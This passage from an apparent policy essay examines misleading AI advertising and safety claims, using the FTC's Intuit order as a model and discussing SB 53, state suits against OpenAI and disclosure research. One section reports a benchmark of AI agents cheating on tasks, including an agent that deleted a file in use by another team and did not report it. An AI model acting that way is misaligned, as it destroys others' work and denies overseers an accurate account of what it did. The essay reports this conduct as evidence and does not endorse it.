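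One of the states' claims is that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A court can judge this claim without deciding how safe is safe enough. "Adequate" is open to argument, but the court can compare what the company told the public about its tests with what it did.

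OpenAI points to the protections it has added, including ChatGPT for Teens, introduced in August. The Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The new version can't make an earlier advertisement true, though it may weaken the argument for a court order. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the teen protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

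The company also says that no system can be perfect. That is true, but it helps the company only if parents understood that from the advertising. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* predicts that OpenAI will also argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes. That argument would be stronger against a claim about a harmful conversation than against one about the LinkedIn advertisement, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

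The New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act. A judge added $567 million in other relief in August, bringing the total to $942 million. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the eight states are using that case as their template. The verdict shows that a company can lose a very large case over what it told the public about children's safety, but it does not show that OpenAI's statements were false, and it is not a precedent for courts in other states.

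Some remedies the states want have little to do with advertising. The eight states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. In September, Florida asked a court to block OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, among other restrictions, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If Jones thought an order about the word "free" was too broad for Intuit, a judge may well question whether a ban on developing a model is related closely enough to a misleading statement to parents.

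The FTC may bring its own case. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials. With both, its lawyers could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew at the time. The demands are part of an investigation and do not mean either company broke the law.

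### When safeguards protect only some users

A safety claim is most like Intuit's "free" claim when it rests on a real safeguard, such as a filter, refusal rule or age check, that covers only part of the audience.

Some safeguards are off until someone turns them on. ChatGPT's parental controls, for example, work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. This is milder than Intuit's restriction, because a parent can set up the controls, whereas a homeowner could not make her tax return "simple". But if a company advertises the controls without mentioning the set-up, a parent may assume they are already working.

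An AI product's failure rate can depend on what "safe" means. In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI chatbots and search tools on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that about 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9%, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The failure rate therefore more than halves if "safe" means only that an answer won't keep someone from voting. It also varied widely between products. ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten, and Anthropic's Claude about one time in three.

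Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products. The testers said they got comparable results on the web, McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, people who ask Claude about voting through another company's app may not get the safeguards, and few of them would know. An advertisement that promised "Claude's election safeguards" without naming an interface would have the same flaw as Intuit's. If the testers are right, the errors had little to do with the developer interface, because the safeguards did not prevent them on Anthropic's own website either. That would be worse for voters, but a regulator would not have to work out which users had the protection.

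Neither explanation proves that Anthropic made a false claim. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) referred to earlier work to "direct people to accurate voting information". Claude could link to an official website and still give the wrong deadline above the link. A careful reader might notice that directing people to accurate information is different from providing it. Many other readers would probably expect the deadline to be right, though only a copy test could show how many.

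Safety can also differ between models with the same brand name. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

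A promise that "Gemini agents do the job properly" would therefore be much less accurate for one model than for the other. Whether this counts as gating depends on which model Google supplies on each plan and whether users can choose. The scores are for models, not subscriptions, so they don't show that free users get the model that cheats more. If a company gave free users that model while advertising the better model's score, it would be promoting a level of safety its free product didn't have.

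Cheating is also only one kind of failure. An agent that never cheats could still give a teenager dangerous medical advice. Gray Swan separately tests how well safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model could rank quite differently on that test. The 8.0% is also an average, so a model would get that score if it cheated every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. A customer whose work resembled those two would find it very unreliable.

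Finally, a company can **withdraw a safeguard later**. Before its bankruptcy, Character.AI voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. In October, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that these limits were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A parent who had read about the limits a year earlier would have no reason to check whether a new owner had kept them.

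### The bans on false safety statements in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses statements about catastrophic risks from AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these risks include a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or to at least $1 billion in damage. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

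California's SB 53 prohibits all the companies it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks. The larger ones must also avoid such statements about whether they follow the safety framework that the law requires them to publish, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). So SB 53 could apply if a developer falsely said it had tested a model's ability to help build biological weapons. It would not normally apply to a false promise about parental controls, which remains a matter for ordinary consumer law.

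SB 53 exempts a company's statements if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exception while revising the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Section 5 has no equivalent exception, since an advertiser can deceive people without meaning to. But SB 53 also covers statements that don't appear in an advertisement or reach a consumer. A misleading blog post for policymakers could violate it.

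The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit after a violation could easily cost more.

The rule may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed about what the framework required. A company that writes its own rules can often argue, when the wording is unclear, that its reading was reasonable. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so the group could not take the dispute to court itself.

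The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, included a similar rule. It barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents the act required. The state later agreed to rewrite the act along the lines of SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet.

### Would companies say less about safety?

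Companies that can be sued over what they say about safety may decide to say less. Commenters discussed this problem under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explanation of the law. One pointed out that developers already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another replied that a penalty can always add to those reasons. But according to one comment, a penalty for false statements made in bad faith could still do more good than harm if the law also forces companies to say enough.

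SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A developer that reports a critical safety incident must include a short, plain description of what happened, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Developers may redact what they publish, but must justify the redactions on grounds such as trade secrets or cybersecurity, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes. A company could still write these documents vaguely.

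The objection is stronger for consumer products, where companies often have no duty to publish their test results. Suppose one chatbot maker reports that its filter missed 3% of self-harm messages in a test in May, while another says only that it cares deeply about young people. The first company's report is useful to parents, but it also gives a plaintiff's lawyer a number to attack. The second company has said almost nothing that anyone could prove false. Deception law can therefore put more pressure on the company that was more open.

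That pressure has limits. The 3% figure is not deceptive if the test was sound and the company described it accurately. It would become deceptive if the company turned it into "our filter keeps your child safe". Parents also want reassurance, so a company that stops talking about safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI still called its protections "industry-leading" on the day eight states sued it.

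Lawmakers could reduce the remaining risk by extending SB 53's good-faith exception to voluntary reports of safety tests, while leaving advertisements under the ordinary rule. Researchers would still get the failure rates, and a company could not use the exception to defend a slogan aimed at parents. Reports and advertisements would be hard to separate when a company quotes its own report in an advertisement, but the ordinary rule should apply then because the company is using the report to sell the product.

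New Mexico's case against Meta relied on what the company allegedly knew, so a chatbot maker might also decide that it is legally safer not to find out how often its filter fails. The substantiation rule weakens this incentive, because a company that advertises a working filter without testing it has already broken the law. But a company that makes no specific claim about its filter can still avoid testing it.

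## What would AI companies have to disclose, and would it work?

The FTC's order let Intuit keep advertising a free product that most people couldn't use, but required the company to state next to the word "free" how many people the claim was true for. The Fifth Circuit vacated the order, but that requirement is still a useful model for AI advertising.

### What the FTC ordered Intuit to disclose

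Part I of the FTC's *Order* set these rules:

1. If a product was free for everyone, Intuit could call it free without adding anything.
2. If it wasn't, Intuit had to state beside the word "free" what percentage of US taxpayers qualified. If most didn't qualify, it could say that instead of giving the number.
3. Intuit then had to give all the conditions of the offer, clearly enough to leave "no reasonable probability" of a misunderstanding.
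4. If an advertisement was too short or too small for the conditions, Intuit could leave them out, but not the percentage or the statement about the majority. It also had to direct people to a web page with the conditions, and an online advertisement had to link to that page.
5. Intuit had to prove that an advertisement lacked space. Its own website, app and emails never counted as lacking space.

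A disclosure behind a link or in a pop-up did not count as "beside" the claim. In a television commercial, the disclosure had to appear on screen and in the soundtrack at the same time, even if "free" appeared in only one. The four seconds of faint text in Intuit's courtroom commercial would have failed both requirements.

In early 2024, a narrator could have complied with the second rule by saying, "About 37% of taxpayers qualify." Intuit would have had difficulty arguing that it couldn't calculate this figure, because it was already publishing it. Bedoya noted that the company's website displayed "~37% of filers qualify" on the day the FTC issued the order, and ProPublica found the figure in an online TurboTax advertisement.

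The FTC had also used percentages in this way before. In its appeal brief, it cited a case in which the Fifth Circuit upheld an order requiring the seller of a baldness treatment to disclose that the treatment did not work in about 95% of cases.

### Why the state settlement was not enough for the FTC

Intuit had already agreed to disclosures in its settlement with the states. The terms, set out in the New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs' *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2022), differ from the FTC's in what viewers learn about their chances of qualifying.

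| Type of advertisement | State settlement | FTC order |
|---|---|---|
| One with enough room | The "existence and category" of the limits, and that not all taxpayers qualify | The percentage who qualify, or that most don't, and all the conditions |
| Short video | The same on screen. The narrator must also say that not all taxpayers qualify, unless the video lasts eight seconds or less | The percentage, or that most don't qualify, on screen and aloud, and where to find the conditions |
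| Search result or other small online advertisement | That eligibility requirements apply, with a link to them | The percentage, or that most don't qualify, with a link to the conditions |
| Intuit's own website | All the limits, or a link to them close to the claim | The percentage, or that most don't qualify, and all the conditions |

The Commission objected mainly that Intuit could satisfy the "category" requirement with the words "simple returns only". Novemsky's survey had shown that this phrase failed to warn many of the people who needed it.

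"Not all taxpayers qualify" adds little, because it would be true whether 99% of taxpayers qualified or 1% did. "Most taxpayers don't qualify" at least gives a homeowner who thinks her return is simple a reason to check whether she qualifies.

Intuit (2024) gave a reasonable reply in its request to suspend the order during its appeal. The request included a statement by Nick Soukas, a senior marketing executive, who argued that a percentage doesn't show who qualifies. Some eligible people might assume they were in the majority who don't qualify and pay for a return they could have filed for free. Soukas added that very short videos are aimed mainly at younger people, who are more likely to qualify than taxpayers in general. A national figure of 37% could therefore be too low for an audience of students.

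The Commission called this speculative because it assumed that people can't understand a clear, factual statement. It added that people would have the conditions in front of them and could check whether they qualified. It was also unconvinced by Intuit's warning that the disclosures would overload people with information. Golder, the company's marketing expert, had not tested this, and had assumed that Intuit would paste a 157-word description from its website into its advertisements. But the Commission cited no test of its own wording either, so although it had good evidence that "simple returns" failed, it had much less evidence that a percentage would succeed.

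Soukas also complained that competitors could keep using "simple returns" while Intuit could not. The Commission answered that a company can't defend a deceptive advertisement by pointing to others. That is legally correct, but if only one company makes a disclosure, it could lose customers to a rival with a worse offer and a simpler slogan.

### A draft standard for AI companies

An AI company could comply with the order's first rule too easily. Almost anyone can open a free chatbot account, so the company could say its product is free for everyone, even if most people run out of free use before they finish the advertised task. A standard for AI therefore has to use the share of people for whom the advertised claim is true instead of the share who qualify.

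The standard below is a proposal based on the Intuit order, and no regulator has adopted it. The figures in the sample advertisements are invented.

- **A price claim**, such as "free" or "unlimited", would state the cap and the share of new users who reach it while doing the advertised task.
- **A capability claim** would state the tier, the setting, the kind of task tested and the typical success rate.
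- **A safety claim** would state the harm tested, the users covered, the app or other interface, and the failure rate.

A company could leave these details out if its claim held for at least 90% of the people it was aimed at. The order had no such exception, but AI products need one because hardly any work every time. The threshold matches the 10% mentioned in the Firestone case. The exception would not cover safety claims, since a filter that fails for one child in ten is a serious problem.

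The order's other rules would also apply. The company would have to put the disclosure beside the claim, and speak it if the claim was spoken. In a very short advertisement, the company would still have to state the rate, but it could link to the rest if it proved that it lacked space for the full disclosure.

| Claim | Misleading advertisement | Compliant advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | "Turn your idea into a video, free." *Limits apply.* | "Make up to 30 seconds of video a day, free. 65% of new users reach the limit before finishing their first video." |
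| Capability | "Hand over your receipts. Get your accounts." *Filmed on the $200 plan.* | "On the $200 plan's 'thorough' setting, our assistant drafts accounts from printed receipts. In tests for 500 small shops, 72% of drafts had no serious mistakes." |
| Safety | "The chatbot that's safe for your teenager." | "On teen accounts in our app, our filter let through self-harm instructions in 3% of hour-long test conversations. It doesn't cover teenagers who sign up as adults." |

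The compliant advertisements are less attractive, partly by design. Someone who wants a ten-second clip can see that the free plan will probably be enough, and a shop owner with handwritten receipts knows not to pay $200.

The safety example gives a rate per conversation because a rate per message would make the product sound much safer than it is. If a filter misses 3% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a teenager who asks 20 times has about a 46% chance of getting at least one request past it (1 − 0.97²⁰). A company could accurately advertise "97% blocked", but most parents would misunderstand the number.

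### Where the standard could fail

Companies would first try to influence **who counts as a user**. The 65% in the video advertisement should cover everyone who tries to make a video within 30 days of signing up, including people who leave when they reach the limit, but not account holders who never try.

A company could still manipulate a measure based on new users by giving everyone a generous allowance for the first month, publishing a low figure, and cutting the allowance in the second. To prevent this, the company could measure users again in their third month and advertise the less favourable result.

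**Companies would calculate their own rates** from records nobody else can see. The Intuit order partly dealt with this problem by requiring the company to keep complaints, refund requests, a copy of each different TurboTax advertisement and the records needed to prove compliance. It also let FTC staff pose as customers. But these powers applied to one company after a finding of deception, and an industry-wide standard would need similar powers in law.

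Test accounts would help even without access to a company's records. If a regulator opened 100 accounts and tried to make a typical video with each, its estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That would be accurate enough to expose a company that advertised 40% when the true figure was 65%, but not one that advertised 60%.

If a product changes every week, a published figure will quickly go out of date. The company could put the month and model name next to the figure, replace it at least every three months, and update it sooner after a change likely to move it by more than five points. A company knows immediately when cutting its free allowance has made its advertisement wrong, but it may not know that a new model is worse at reading receipts until it runs the test again.

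**Selective testing** is harder to detect. Suppose an assistant's true success rate is 70%, and the company tests it on 20 different sets of 100 tasks. By luck, the best result will typically be about 79%. If the company advertises only that result, its disclosure can be accurate in every detail and still overstate the assistant's success rate. The company should register each test before running it and publish all the results. It should also draw the tasks from what its customers actually ask for, with their permission, because otherwise it can choose easy ones.

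A start-up with only 40 new users can't reliably estimate the share who reach the cap. If 24 of them did, the figure would be 60%, give or take about 15 points. The firm could state the cap and say it has too few users to give a rate. For capability claims, it might share a test with other firms or make a narrower claim that is cheaper to check. An exemption for safety claims would be much harder to justify, because a small company's chatbot can harm a child as easily as a large company's can.

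### Can the government require companies to say this?

Intuit argued that the FTC's order violated the First Amendment by forcing it to say something it didn't want to say. The Fifth Circuit vacated the order without ruling on this argument, so the argument would come up again if a regulator tried to impose the draft standard.

The leading case is *Zauderer* (1985), about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost. He did not want to add that clients might still owe certain expenses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which generally opposes this kind of regulation. Ohio required him to, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement. Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its offer if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing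 deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

This test is much easier for the government to satisfy than strict scrutiny, which Intuit wanted. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling reason for the requirement and must show that no less restrictive measure would work.

The FTC argued that the number of taxpayers who qualified was a plain fact, and that Intuit had admitted it. Intuit replied that the relevant group was people who file online, so a figure for all taxpayers was misleading and therefore controversial. The consumer group Public Citizen (2024) answered in a brief supporting the FTC that Intuit had advertised to all taxpayers, and that it preferred a different figure but did not seriously dispute that this one was true. The FTC and Public Citizen both relied on a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision about cigarette warnings, under which a disclosure is controversial if its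 truth is unsettled or its subject is part of a current political dispute.

The FTC has the better argument on Intuit's facts, because *Zauderer* also involved an offer that sounded free but had an unstated cost. Even the Washington Legal Foundation, which wants courts to read the decision narrowly, accepts that Ohio was trying to keep people from falling for a "no fees" advertisement.

A disclosure standard for all AI companies would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the Intuit order, because the FTC had found Intuit's advertising deceptive before it ordered the disclosure. A general rule would also apply to companies that had misled nobody. In an August 2026 brief in another Fifth Circuit case, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that a required statement is controversial when it works against the sale the company is proposing. If courts accepted that, the government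 could hardly ever require a seller to disclose that a product fails for most people. But many useful facts discourage some buyers, including the expenses that the lawyer in *Zauderer* had to disclose.

A recent New York law is closer to AI. Since 2025, it has required retailers to disclose next to a price when an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. According to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge*, the notice must read, in capitals, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." In October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed a challenge to the law by retailers.

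The retailers argued that a statement can be literally true and still too misleading to count as factual. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes Rakoff's answer that the notice is necessarily accurate because the law applies only to retailers that set prices this way. He also wrote that even if some literally true statements fell outside *Zauderer*, the retailers had not plausibly shown that this one was misleading.

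They appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports them and argues that the court should apply strict scrutiny, but that the law would fail any First Amendment test, partly because satisfying consumers' curiosity is not a legitimate government interest. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the state in February.

The Chamber's point about curiosity has some force against a notice that applies whether or not the retailer has misled anyone. It is weaker against the draft standard, because a company would have to disclose its failure rate only if it made a claim that the rate undermines. The company could avoid the disclosure by making a more modest claim.

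Price disclosures would probably be the easiest to defend, because a company can count how many people reach a cap. A success rate is less clearly factual, since it depends on which tasks the testers chose and who judged the results. Safety disclosures would be the hardest to defend. Most people agree on what counts as instructions for self-harm, but a required failure rate for "harmful political content" would involve the kind of political dispute that the Fifth Circuit described.

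Courts have also rejected disclosure rules that take up too much of an advertisement. The FTC's brief discussed a 2019 case in which an appeals court rejected a San Francisco warning that had to fill 20% of a soft-drink advertisement, because the city's own study suggested that 10% would be enough. In 2011, the Fifth Circuit struck down disclosure rules that prevented lawyers from running short advertisements. A regulator would therefore be wise to require only one number and a link in a six-second video, and leave the details to the linked page.

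### Do disclosures correct a strong headline claim?

Hardly anyone reads terms behind a link. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A short page on who can use a product for free would probably attract more readers than a licence. Still, the study is a good reason to put the most important number in the advertisement itself.

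Prominent disclosures can also fail. The FTC tested testimonials with a clear and prominent "Results not typical", and with a stronger disclaimer that people were not likely to have similar results. According to its Endorsement Guides, neither adequately reduced the impression that the results were representative. Neither disclaimer gave a figure for the typical result, so the tests don't show whether a disclosure such as "72% of drafts had no serious mistakes" would work better.

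Research on AI labels suggests that people can believe a disclosure and still not use it. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They randomly told people that an AI or a human expert had written it, or said nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

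This is only indirect evidence about advertising. A good argument is still good if a machine wrote it, so readers may have had no reason to discount the message. A homeowner who learns that most taxpayers don't qualify for the free product has a much better reason to change her expectations.

In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work. This supports Soukas's worry about competition, since a company that discloses something unwelcome may lose trust while a competitor that keeps quiet does not. But the experiments were about disclosing the use of AI in general, not the limits of a particular product.

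The most encouraging evidence comes from lending. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) ran a field experiment with a chain of payday lenders, randomly varying what customers saw when they took out a loan. Customers who saw in dollars how the fees add up over several months were about 11% less likely to borrow again in the next four months, a useful but modest effect. The information was specific, and customers saw it while they were dealing with the lender.

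A disclosure with a modest effect might not be enough to make an advertisement lawful. If one had corrected a fifth of the mistaken people in Novemsky's survey, his main figure for the share mistaken would have fallen only from 52.7% to 42%, still far more than a significant minority. Hauser's study found no detectable difference from a larger disclaimer, which is consistent with an effect this weak.

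None of these studies tested a percentage beside a "free" claim, so a regulator that prescribed the exact wording would be guessing. It could instead require companies to prove that customers understand the wording they choose, an approach Lauren Willis proposed in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015).

For the video advertisement, the company could run a copy test with several hundred people who have never used the product. Suppose 65% of new users reach the limit before finishing a video, and those who expect a free video are just as likely to reach it as anyone else. The advertisement would then mislead fewer than 10% of viewers only if no more than about 15% of them expected to finish a video for free (0.15 × 0.65 ≈ 0.10). If 30% still expected this after seeing the disclosure, the company would have to change the advertisement, even if the disclosure was in large type.

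### Would something else work better?

Changing the headline claim is usually the best remedy, because it leaves less to correct. The video company could advertise "30 free seconds of video a day", which is true for everyone who signs up. Under the draft standard, it would not have to disclose a rate unless the rest of the advertisement showed a two-minute film. After the Intuit case, the FTC advised marketers to qualify their claims and not to make people search a website for the truth. InfoLawGroup's *The Power of "Free"* quotes a similar FTC warning against relying on a "disclosure" to correct a deceptive claim.

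An honest company that narrows its headline from "free" to "30 free seconds" will probably attract fewer people and lose some who would have been happy with 30 seconds. Capabilities that depend on many things, such as an assistant's ability to prepare a shop's accounts, are also harder to describe accurately in a short headline.

**A warning before the user invests effort** reaches her while she can still leave easily. The state settlement requires Intuit to tell people that they don't qualify for Free Edition as soon as it can reasonably know. Intuit must also let customers who move from the free version to a paid one return without re-entering their data. The FTC's order contained neither requirement, although both address the homeowner's problem more directly than a percentage does.

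AI companies could often warn people even earlier than Intuit can. When someone uploads a 300-page contract, the company can check its length and immediately tell her that the free plan will cover only the first 80 pages. A video service can estimate from the request whether the result will exceed the daily limit. If someone reaches the limit halfway through, the company can let her download what she has made so far.

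Warnings can help with unreliable answers too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. This worked because the warning appeared next to the answer it applied to. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help people decide which answer to check.

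Under the first-contact rule, an early warning does not make the original advertisement lawful. The warning reduces the harm to people who have already responded, but a company should not treat it as permission to keep the misleading headline.

**Refunds** compensate people and make a misleading claim less profitable. The state settlement required Intuit to give the fund's administrator customers' contact details and the amounts they had paid, so that the administrator could send them money directly. An AI company could offer refunds without waiting for a lawsuit, by automatically refunding anyone who reached a limit on the advertised task, upgraded within the hour and cancelled within two weeks.

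The refund should be automatic because many people won't fill in a form to recover $20. Some customers would abuse the offer by finishing a project and then cancelling, so the company might reasonably refund only the unused part of the month. Refunds do nothing for people who wasted time on the product but never paid. They are also a poor remedy for a false safety claim, because returning a parent's subscription fee does little to make up for harm to her child.

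Independent testing is most valuable for safety claims and for capabilities that buyers can't easily judge. A parent who tries a filter a few times can't tell how often it fails, but an outside laboratory can run thousands of conversations on teen accounts to find out. Testers should keep some questions secret so that companies can't train their models to pass. They should also buy ordinary subscriptions so that they test what customers get.

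The main difficulties are paying for the tests and keeping the testers independent. If companies choose and pay the testers, a strict laboratory may lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign the testers and charge companies according to their revenue, which would also protect small firms. It would still need rules on how companies advertise the results. "Independently tested for teen safety" would mislead parents if the laboratory had tested only for bullying, or if the filter had failed the test.
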